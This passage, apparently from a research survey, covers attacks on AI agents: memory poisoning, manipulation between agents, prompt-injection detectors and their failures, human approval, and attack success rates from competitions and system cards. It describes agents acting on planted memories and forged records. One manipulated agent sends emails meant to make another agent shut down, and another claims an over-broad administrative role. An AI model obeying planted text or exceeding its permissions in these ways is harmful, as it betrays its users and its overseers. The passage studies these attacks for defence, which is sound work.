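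Pulipaka and colleagues paired 700 documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories an attacker might want to plant. 500 of the memories concerned the assistant's conversation, such as a brand preference, and 200 concerned its actions, such as where to upload files. The researchers used one template, which a language model had refined by trial and error. The attacker could not see the user's memories or take part in later conversations.

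The researchers tested the later steps separately by adding successfully planted memories to a store of ordinary ones and starting a new conversation. The table shows the results for memories about actions, when the model managed its own memory and the later task related to what the attacker had planted.

| Model | Stored the memory | Software retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
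| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at refusing to store the memories than at ignoring them afterwards. Multiplying its three rates gives an overall attack success rate of under 4 percent, almost entirely because the model stored so few of the memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the steps themselves, attacks on actions succeeded from start to finish in 3 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model. If the later task was unrelated to the memory, the rate was at most 5 percent.

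The storage rate also depends on the product around the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer planted memories when the researchers gave it a set-up like Claude's or Gemini's. They also tried some of the attacks on the public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. Because they chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, these figures show that the results carry over to real products but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

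Torres and colleagues studied an office assistant that reads email and calendar invitations. They combined five published memory systems with four models, gave each agent the memories of a simulated working week, and ran 16 attack scenarios five times each. In one scenario, the agent read an email saying that a colleague's address had changed, and later sent mail meant for that colleague to the attacker.

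On average, the agents stored 98 percent of the planted texts and acted on them about 60 percent of the time. The high storage rate is weak evidence of the models' judgement, because most of these systems save whatever they receive. How often the agents acted on the texts varied a good deal with the system's design. ExpeL, which treats memories as examples of past work instead of facts, acted on as few as 28 percent.

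The researchers wrote each attack both as a command and as a description that stated a false fact or made a polite request. A GPT model asked to look for prompt injections detected 85 percent of the commands and 6 percent of the descriptions. DataFilter, a model trained for this purpose, detected none.

Descriptions worked better than commands for leaking sensitive information. But they seldom got an agent to exceed limits its user had set, such as never sending email without review, because the agents treated the descriptions as optional.

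Motwani's test supports the idea that models are more likely to save text to memory when it is worded plainly rather than bluntly. The five commercial models she tested saved something from 132 of 250 plainly worded documents (53 percent) and from 34 of 290 bluntly worded ones (12 percent).

All of these experiments used invented users and tasks. The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Microsoft (2026), which found companies planting memories to promote themselves. Their websites had a button to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email.

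Real businesses made these attempts. Microsoft does not report how many succeeded, but says the effect varied between assistants and over time. It advises users to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. That would work here because an entry praising an unfamiliar company stands out, but users might miss a changed email address for a colleague.

### Remedies for poisoned memory

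*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences by whether they apply when the agent writes a memory, reads it or is about to act on it. Recording each memory's origin helps at all three points. Louck argues that the software has to record the origin when the agent writes the memory, before a summary can erase it.

Motwani compared two ways of using these labels, showing them to the model and having the software enforce them. She planted 150 items per model, worded simply and not adapted to the defence. With no defence, the items caused a wrong action in 2 percent of cases on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93 percent on the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. Showing the labels to the model cut the rate to 1 percent or less on four of the six models, but it was still 15 percent on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67 percent on Llama.

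Under enforcement, an untrusted memory could not start an action, and the software asked the user to confirm any untrusted detail before the agent used it. No attacks then succeeded on five of the models. About 5 percent succeeded on Llama, all because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. When that user approved half of the bad requests, 15 percent of attacks succeeded.

Enforcement also interferes with legitimate requests, because real suppliers send new bank details by email and the user had to vouch for each such fact once. When there was no attack, the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user fell to 86 percent for every model, from between 89 and 100 percent. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real user might look it up in the attacker's email.

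Labels are less useful for deciding what to believe. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plainly worded false statements to a memory store. When they made up 1.2 percent of the store, the agent's accuracy on a standard set of questions fell from 85 to 30 percent. Ranking trusted sources higher made no measurable difference at the default setting. A stronger setting raised accuracy from 32 to 70 percent in a store where most outside content was harmless. But when the correct answers had come from outside, the stronger setting excluded them too, and accuracy fell to 4 percent.

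The software can also review each memory before saving it. Karunanidhi's filter caught 83 percent of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false statements, which contained no commands for it to detect.

Torres and colleagues had more success with a reviewer that also checked who had sent the information, whether it contradicted other memories and whether it could redirect messages. With the three stronger models, the strictest version let through 15 percent of the attacks on average, with little loss of usefulness, but with the small Llama 3.1 8B it let through 77 percent. Adding a second check at retrieval brought the attacks' overall success rate below 12 percent on the stronger models and to 20 percent on Llama.

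None of those attackers knew about the review. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a simpler defence against attackers who could adapt to it. The defence was a set of carefully worded instructions not to save memories from outside documents. For memories about conversation, the storage rate on Kimi K2.6 rose from 6.2 to 64.6 percent once the attack adapted. The rate stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

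A third remedy is to make untrusted memories expire. In Motwani's test they expired after 20 sessions, which limited how long a planted memory could last but didn't stop the agent from using it before then. Expiry also deleted some genuine facts before the agent needed them. The agent's own notes have to expire too, because deleting only the text copied from old documents gave the same results as no defence.

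Even full enforcement might not have stopped the promotional buttons that Microsoft found. The text from these buttons reaches the assistant as the user's own request, so software that assigns trust by channel would label the resulting memory as coming from the user.

### Messages between agents

An agent can hand part of a task to another agent and receive the result as a message. The reply enters the first agent's context much as a tool response does, but the other agent can also ask questions and change its approach based on the answers. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that when several agents share one message history, as in group chats in the AutoGen framework, a single poisoned message reaches all of them.

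Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, showed how one agent can mislead another during a legitimate exchange. Its researchers built a financial assistant that requested market news from a research assistant run by someone else. The two communicated through Agent2Agent, an open protocol that lets agents keep track of a conversation over several messages.

In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions before delivering the news. The financial assistant's answers revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and its conversation with the user. In the second, the extra messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had not asked for. This attack required knowledge of the financial assistant's tools.

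The user received the news summary as expected. The messages in between appeared only in the developer's view, and an ordinary product would probably hide them. The researchers built both agents. They give no success rate and had not seen the attack in real use. They attribute the problem to agents' trust in the agents they work with, and found no flaw in the protocol.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe a case that combines memory with messages. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and access to a chat server. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to help write a "constitution" for the server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher could still edit the document.

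He then added special days when agents were to behave in certain ways. Ash refused to follow the additions about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal until Ash complied. Ash sent another agent manipulative emails intended to make it shut down, and removed people from the server if the document listed them as banned. Ash also shared the link with other agents and explained the document to them, though nobody had told it to.

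Reviewing the memory before saving it would not have helped, because the link never changed. Invariant Labs proposed comparing a tool description's current text with a stored checksum, and the same check would have revealed the edits.

The agents ran on real services, but the researchers disregarded a security warning from OpenClaw, the software they used, against letting strangers talk to an agent. Shapira and colleagues also report only that Ash passed the document on, and do not describe another agent obeying it. In a separate attempt, an agent decoded a disguised message meant to spread from agent to agent and refused to post it.

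In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) did produce sustained spread on an isolated network of OpenClaw agents. Their attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials and passed through as many as five agents in a row. None of these studies documents such spread among agents in ordinary use.

### What authentication leaves open

An agent that acts on messages needs to know who sent them. When a stranger changed his display name to that of the owner of an agent called Ash, Ash noticed because his permanent user number on the chat service did not match the owner's. But when the stranger opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash accepted him as the owner and deleted its memory files at his request. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user number in the agent's instructions so that it can check the sender's identity in any channel. For messages between agents,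 Palo Alto Networks recommends cryptographically signed descriptions of each agent's identity and abilities, which an impostor cannot forge.

A signature shows who sent a message but not whether the sender has been misled. Ash did send the link to the constitution, and a signature would have confirmed that. If the office worker's assistant tells a purchasing agent that the plant seller is the regular supplier, that message is authentic too. The purchasing agent also needs to know that the claim came from a stranger's email, so the message has to include the claim's source.

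Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that signed identities do not stop someone from subverting a trusted agent, so it also recommends that a person approve important actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. For the flower order, the worker would have a chance to spot the mistake if the approval request named the plant seller's email as the source, rather than only her own assistant.

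## Why exploit detection and injection filters miss these attacks

An assistant that orders flowers from the wrong supplier because of a false memory would probably not set off any alarm on the company's network. The plant seller has only sent an email, and most security software looks for signs of a break-in.

### What conventional tools look for

The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards agency NIST, describes three ways to detect an attack. A tool can compare activity with patterns from known attacks, with what is normal for that network or user, or with how a communication protocol should work. These methods are suited to detecting intruders who have to run their own program on the victim's computer, because doing so leaves traces.

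In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park argues that an attacker no longer has to run a program if an AI agent will act on text. In TrendAI's support-desk simulation, for example, the attacker supplied only a ticket, and the agent turned the ticket's text into database commands that encrypted customers' email addresses.

| Sign of an attack | Tool that looks for it | Why the ticket did not show it |
|---|---|---|
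| Known malicious file | Antivirus software | The ticket was new, ordinary text |
| Malformed input | Web application firewall | The text was valid input for the ticket form |
| New process or unusual system call | Monitoring software on the computer | The agent and database were already running, and the database's own encryption function did the work |
| Stolen credentials | Login monitoring | The agent used its own account and approved tools |

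Park concludes that conventional monitoring has nothing unusual to flag. That is true of each command taken alone, but the agent's job was to set the priority of one ticket at a time, so a tool that counted changes could have flagged it for rewriting the whole customer table. Such a tool would have been much less likely to catch a single inflated refund.

Conventional tools still help when an attack makes the agent do something outside its usual activity. Software that watches for new processes could detect the harmful program in the altered copy of geopy when it starts. A firewall that allows connections only to approved destinations would stop an agent from sending a private file to a stranger's server, much as a sandbox stopped OpenDevin. But attackers can also use destinations that the company has approved. EchoLeak sent data out through one of Microsoft's services, and in another TrendAI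 simulation the agent posted secret keys as a comment on the company's own support site.

### Filters built for prompt injection

Some developers add guardrails, which are separate models that check what an agent reads or does. Choi and colleagues tested two from LlamaFirewall, a free toolkit from Meta. Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that estimates whether incoming text contains an attack. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to check whether the agent's actions fit the user's request.

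Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of 935 instruction injections (34.9 percent) and none of 108 agent data injections. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 and referred the other 14 to a person. Its explanation was correct for only one of those 14, so a reviewer who relied on its explanations would usually have looked for the wrong problem. Agent data injections succeeded about as often with either guardrail as with none. The success rate was 49.1 percent with no guardrail, 50.0 percent with Prompt Guard 2, and 45.4 percent with AlignmentCheck.

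Even the 326 detections added little protection in this test, because the agent's model ignored almost all of the instruction injections without any guardrail.

Prompt Guard 2 misses forged records because Meta trained it to recognise wording typical of injected commands, and a forged record contains none. AlignmentCheck misses them because the agent's task has not changed. If a user asks for the maintainer's fix and the agent applies what it takes to be that fix, its action fits the request. AlignmentCheck also reads the same context as the agent, including the forged name, and has no independent record to check the name against.

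*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a more general weakness in filters, which check whether a text looks or behaves like an injection but not whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task. Because an attacker controls the text, he can change its appearance without changing his goal. Checking the action against the task would help with many instruction injections, but AlignmentCheck's results suggest it would not be enough against forged data.

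Detectors also struggle with false claims when nobody forges a record. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed authority for an action, for example by citing a company policy, and the other made a neutral request. They used AUROC to measure how well two classifiers told the versions apart. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so guessing gives 0.5. The original Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

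This was a hard test for classifiers that saw only the email, because the email could not show whether the user had authorized the sender. Some neutral emails also invited a reply from the assistant, so the two versions could be very similar.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed rule can solve the problem. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. A rule that rejects such claims will block genuine approvals, and one that accepts them will let through invented ones. Their argument is informal and assumes that the agent has no evidence about the claim when it decides. An agent that could look up the approval in a record the sender cannot edit would not face the same choice.

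### Newer detectors

Detectors have improved, though mainly against planted instructions. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen detectors on the tool responses that agents receive. Liu first collected responses known to be harmless by running the correct tool calls for tasks in *AgentDojo* and τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Liu then planted existing attack texts in the data and ran the same calls again, so any response that changed contained an attack.

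The table gives the share of attacks that six of the detectors caught when Liu set each one to flag 1 percent of harmless texts. BIPIA is an older benchmark of attacks in emails, tables and programming advice.

| Detector | *AgentDojo* | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
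| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA and almost worst on AgentDojo. Its public training data explains much of this, because it includes 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA. The training data also included most of the attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool responses. PIGuard caught 52.1 percent of the tool responses containing those attacks and 55.8 percent of those containing attacks that weren't in its training data. It seems to have learned to recognize whole examples more than the attacks themselves. Horizon-Labs, by contrast, trained its detector on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and the training data that Liu checked contained none of the attacks in the three benchmarks.

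Liu describes these rates as upper bounds because nobody had adapted the attacks to the detectors. Liu also set each threshold using the same harmless texts as in the test, which a company could not do in advance. Both agent benchmarks use instructions as attacks, so the results do not show whether the detectors would catch a forged record. Nobody appears to have published a test of a newer detector on agent data injection.

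Other detectors read the model's internal activity instead of the text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five such methods on two open-weight models, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model. Overall AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. One method, Attention Tracker, measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction. It scored 0.949 on one model and 0.887 on the other for attacks that succeeded, but did much worse on attacks that failed, which another method, PIShield, detected better.

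A developer would care more about successful attacks than failed ones, so a single score for all attacks can favour the wrong detector. Methods such as Attention Tracker need access to the model's internals, which a company using a commercial model usually lacks. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, did not test forged records. Attention Tracker might not detect them, since a model that reads a forged record is still following the user's instruction.

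Judging the agent's output can also work well when the output reveals the attack. The detector in *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.988 on InjecAgent, a set of attacks that try to make agents call harmful tools. It had more trouble with a game in which a model should grant access only to someone who enters the right code. Whether granting access is correct depends on what the player typed, which the detector had not seen. It still ranked most cases correctly, but its F1 was only 0.095 at its standard threshold. Showing it the player's text raised F1 to 0.716, but also exposed it to the attacker's wording and made its ranking slightly worse.

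### False alarms when attacks are rare

A filter that looks accurate in a test can still produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 documents a day, 10 of which contain attacks. A filter that catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless documents would flag 9 attacks and about 1,000 harmless documents, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

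The share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of documents that carry attacks, d is the share of attacks the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags. With p = 0.0001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the result is 0.9 percent. A perfect catch rate would add only one real alarm a day. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would leave about 10 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be real.

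Only a large test can show that a filter is this precise. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of Liu's 1,533 harmless responses from τ-bench at its standard setting, but a filter that wrongly flags 0.2 percent of harmless responses would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting the same result. Such a filter would give the company in the example 200 false alarms a day.

If a filter blocks what it flags, each false alarm can stop the user's task. If the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless documents and its errors are independent, an agent that reads 20 harmless documents for one task has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Some filters have much higher false alarm rates at their standard settings. ProtectAI's second version flagged 30.1 percent of the harmless *AgentDojo* responses in Liu's test, which would have stopped 69.1 percent of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest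 score to a message confirming a password change.

Removing suspicious text instead of stopping the task also hurts the agent's performance when it needs some of the instructions it finds. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested this with agents that work through a computer's command line. On GPT-5.4 mini, one filter reduced how often the agent followed irrelevant instructions from 65 to 3 percent, but the agent's task completion score also fell from 0.36 to 0.01.

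### Human approval as a detector

Many agents ask for approval before they act, so the user can also catch an attack, but only if the request includes something she can check. In Choi and colleagues' demonstrations, the browser agent's requests were too vague to check. The coding agents' requests repeated the forged information, so reading an agent's reasons could make a user more confident in a harmful command.

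Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how often people notice that an agent has misled them. They recruited 303 people online to do ordinary tasks with an agent's help, such as choosing the best job candidate or replying to email. Each person completed three of nine scenarios, all of which contained a planted attack. In the hiring scenario, hidden text changed how the agent ranked the candidates.

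Participants saw one of three kinds of warning: a notice at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

When people saw only the notice, 8.6 percent realized something was wrong, compared with 20.0 percent with the reminders and 25.0 percent with the alerts. Fewer could explain the attack, with 2.7 percent doing so with the notice and 17.2 percent with the alerts. Most people missed the problem even when an alert appeared at the right moment, and the alerts work only if another detector has already found the suspicious output.

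Alerts helped more when people could easily check the agent's answer. In a web search task, alerts raised the share of participants who noticed the attack from 9.8 to 50 percent. When the agent had inflated a price while comparing travel options, the share rose only from 7.9 to 15 percent. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, and some took the warnings as evidence that the system was protecting them.

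The paper's description of its method lists 101, 103 and 99 people for the three warnings, but its results list 183, 60 and 60. With either set of group sizes, the gap between reminders and alerts is small enough to be chance. Technical experts did worse than other participants with the notice alone, 6.8 against 9.6 percent, but that gap is also small enough to be chance.

Li and colleagues measured what people noticed, not what they would approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of approval. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and changed one of the agent's approval requests to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A classifier that Anthropic built to replace these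 requests blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than developers who were. But the commands were plainly dangerous, and a disguised one would be harder to recognise. Anthropic published the figures to support making the classifier the default, and does not report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands.

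Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, users approve 97 percent of requests to run individual actions. That alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the actions are probably safe. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents. People may review an agent better when it asks a few larger questions than when it interrupts them dozens of times a day.

### Signals that remain useful

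An attacker who disguises his text as routine work still needs the agent to use something he wrote, so one useful signal is where the details of an action came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' actions, points out that an ordinary log may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. If it came from the page, a reviewer has a specific reason to look closer.

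Tracing data to its source can fail when attackers try to prevent it. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a system that follows data through groups of agents. When attackers hid the source of the data, split an action between agents or disguised the tool and its target, the system traced 72.5 to 85.9 percent of the paths from planted text to harmful action, and 20.9 to 24.5 percent of the attacks succeeded.

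The sequence of tool calls can also help detect an attack. In *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the agent predicts at each step which tools it might plausibly use next. If it then chooses another tool, the software leaves out passages of outside text one at a time to measure which of them pushed the model towards that choice. Agents often choose an unexpected tool for good reasons, so a second model examines the passages before the software removes any of them.

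Comparing tools would not reveal the buyer's inflated refund, so ActGuard also searches earlier tool responses for the source of details such as addresses and commands. Its final decision still depends on a model identifying the passage it finds as malicious, which may be difficult if that passage is a plausible false record.

Investigators can also use the sequence of tool calls after an attack. *AgentTracer* (2026) starts with one suspicious call and groups the agent's other calls by the goal they served, so investigators can separate the attacker's steps from the user's. This helps only after someone has found the suspicious call. For the forged code review, the software's log would be enough, because it would show that the agent merged the code without fetching it.

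An action's effect can also go beyond what the user requested. A request to summarise reviews should not result in a purchase, even if the agent misidentified what it clicked. Anthropic reports a case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. Nobody had attacked the agent, so a filter looking for planted text would have found nothing.

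Comparing a request with its effect requires facts about the agent's surroundings. The same command can send code to a private project or publish it, so Anthropic's classifier now checks who can read the destination. The classifier missed 12 percent of artificial attacks in a test by the safety organisation Apollo Research. That share fell to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the agent's surroundings. In ChatGPT, OpenAI checks more narrowly whether information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, ChatGPT blocks the transfer or shows the user exactly what it would send.

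None of these effects appears when the office worker's assistant reports a recommendation her colleague never made. The mail service's records would still reveal the forgery, because they contain no message from the colleague with that recommendation.

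## How often attacks succeed in tests, and what has been found in use

The office worker could learn from the mail service's records that one recommendation was forged, but not how often such attacks get past an assistant. Researchers estimate the success rate by attacking agents many times. Published rates range from zero to above 90 percent, even for a single model, because they depend on how good the attacks are, how many attempts the attacker gets and which safeguards are on.

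### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a three-week contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, which published the results in March 2026, designed the 41 scenarios with the UK's AI Security Institute and with companies whose models were tested, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best, but participants could not easily have favoured one company because Gray Swan hid the models' names.

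In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or controlling a house, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. Participants wrote text for one fixed place, such as a product review or a code comment, and tried to make the agent do something harmful related to its task. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might insert a back door into the program.

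To count as a success, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and stay hidden from the user. A program checked the agent's tool calls, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it revealed the attack. Every score had to be above 7. But in seven scenarios Gray Swan checked only the action, so users might have noticed some of the attacks it counted as successes.

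Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3.2 percent of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates for individual models exclude the four scenarios from the opening round.

An attack counts as successful only if the agent also conceals the harmful action, so the success rates are lower than the share of attempts that caused harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 concealed only about a quarter of its harmful actions, which implies that it took the harmful action in around 2 percent of attempts. For a company worried about deleted files, the share of attempts that caused harm is the more relevant figure, since the files are gone whether or not the agent mentions deleting them.

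An average over scenarios also hides differences between them. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted, and Opus 4.5 in 13. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8 percent of attempts on agents that used tools, 3.1 percent on those that operated a computer and 2.5 percent on those that wrote code. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and suggest that these scenarios were harder to attack because the transcripts may resemble what the models saw in safety training. If so, the lower success rate against coding agents reflects the test's design as much as the agents' safety.

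More capable models were not reliably safer. The organisers compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance because there were so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85 percent on those questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The organisers conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

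Most of the models ran without their optional step-by-step reasoning, and Gray Swan asked companies to turn off their guardrails. The success rates therefore apply to the models, not the products people use. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so a model's average depends partly on where skilled attackers spent their time. However, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and the organisers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate.

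One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks presented the whole conversation as a simulation with its own controls, and needed only small changes to fit each scenario. An attacker can therefore reuse most of a text, much as Hofer and colleagues found with attacks optimised across many tasks. But participants knew exactly which action they had to cause, and an outsider would have to find that out before adapting the text.

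### Attacks that work on several models

The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others, taking up to nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario. Attacks that had succeeded against the strongest model, Opus 4.5, worked most often on other models. The sample contained 44 of these, and they succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

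The organisers suggest that an attack must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to overcome strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. Selection could produce much the same pattern, because any attack that beats the hardest target is likely to be one of the best in the competition, and the best attacks should do well against every model. Participants could also adapt a successful attack on one model for use on another, which the organisers acknowledge may have inflated the results. The sample is also small, with 44 attacks from at most 13 scenarios.

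An attacker who has beaten the strongest model has less need to know which model an agent uses. But beating it is difficult. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, and only about 60 (0.5 percent) worked. Attacks developed on a weak, downloadable model will probably fail on the strong ones.

The organisers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models where they had originally worked. At least half worked again, but not all did. The competition had tested each attack only once, so some of its successes depended on luck.

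The reruns also suggest that newer generations of a model resist attacks better. The same attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. The gap may be partly because Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, so nobody had written attacks for it.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A success rate of 0.5 percent sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

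1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.005, the chance of at least one success in k = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. At 139 attempts, the chance exceeds 50 percent.

An attacker can spread his attempts across many people. If the plant seller sends the same email to a thousand offices, and each assistant has a 0.5 percent chance of following it, he can expect about five successes. Any five offices will do, so a success rate that is tolerable to a worker concerned only with her own assistant can still make the attack worthwhile for him.

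The formula is only a rough guide because attempts are not independent. A model that detects a trick once will probably detect it again, and some scenarios may be almost impossible to attack while others are easy. In a test that Anthropic published in July 2026, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 operated a computer, and 0.54 percent of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance of success, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios, but all of its successes came in one scenario.

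Repeated attempts on Opus 4.5 also helped less than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been 38 and 99 percent. The benchmark's rates are much higher than the competition's because the benchmark used attacks that were already strong, while the competition counted everyone's failed experiments.

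An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula suggests, because each refusal may help him write a better text and so raise p. In the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, and participants had not run out of ideas by the end. Some models had steeper rises, which may mark the discovery of an effective approach.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the setting and the number of attempts. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 failed in one coding test. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the attacker had a 78.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced that chance to 57.1 percent.

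Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely get so many attempts, since each failure is another chance for someone to notice them. This is true of attempts on the victim, but the plant seller could subscribe to the same assistant, test emails on his own inbox and send the office worker only the one that worked. The company that runs the assistant would then have to spot his practice emails among its ordinary traffic. His inbox would differ from hers, so an email that worked in his might still fail in hers.

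### Adaptive attacks on published defences

The plant seller could practise against a defence in the same way. Researchers have often tested a new defence with a fixed list of attacks written before it existed, which measures how well it handles attackers who do not adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in October 2025, tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). The researchers used automated search and human attackers to revise their attacks until they worked. These attacks bypassed most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates close to zero.

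These were research defences on models that companies have since replaced, and the attackers had time and computing power to spend on each defence, so the result does not mean that current products would fail 90 percent of the time. It still shows that a near-zero attack success rate means little when nobody has tried to get around the defence. Anthropic cites the paper as a reason for testing its models with attackers that adapt.

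### Figures for newer models

Most of the detailed figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on testing each new model. The cards use a later version of Gray Swan's benchmark, which tests each model against attacks that people wrote for other models in newer competitions. In the July card for Opus 5, an attacker had a 2.0 percent chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for the previous model, Opus 4.8. The chance was 16.5 percent for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

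The comparison between companies is slightly uneven, partly to Anthropic's disadvantage. Anthropic's models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran through their companies' public services, which may have had some. Models also tend to do worse if participants attacked them in the competition that supplied the attacks, and Anthropic warns that this affected the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

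Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September. By then the benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. On this version, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 1.0 percent of cases against Fable 5.1, 9.2 percent against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 24 to 53 percent against most other companies' models.

The figure for Opus 5 rose from 2.0 to 4.8 percent between the two cards, although Anthropic had not released a new version of the model. The added attacks probably account for much of the increase. Anthropic had also begun running the test with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Each rate from this benchmark measures a model's resistance to the attacks included at the time, and the benchmark keeps growing.

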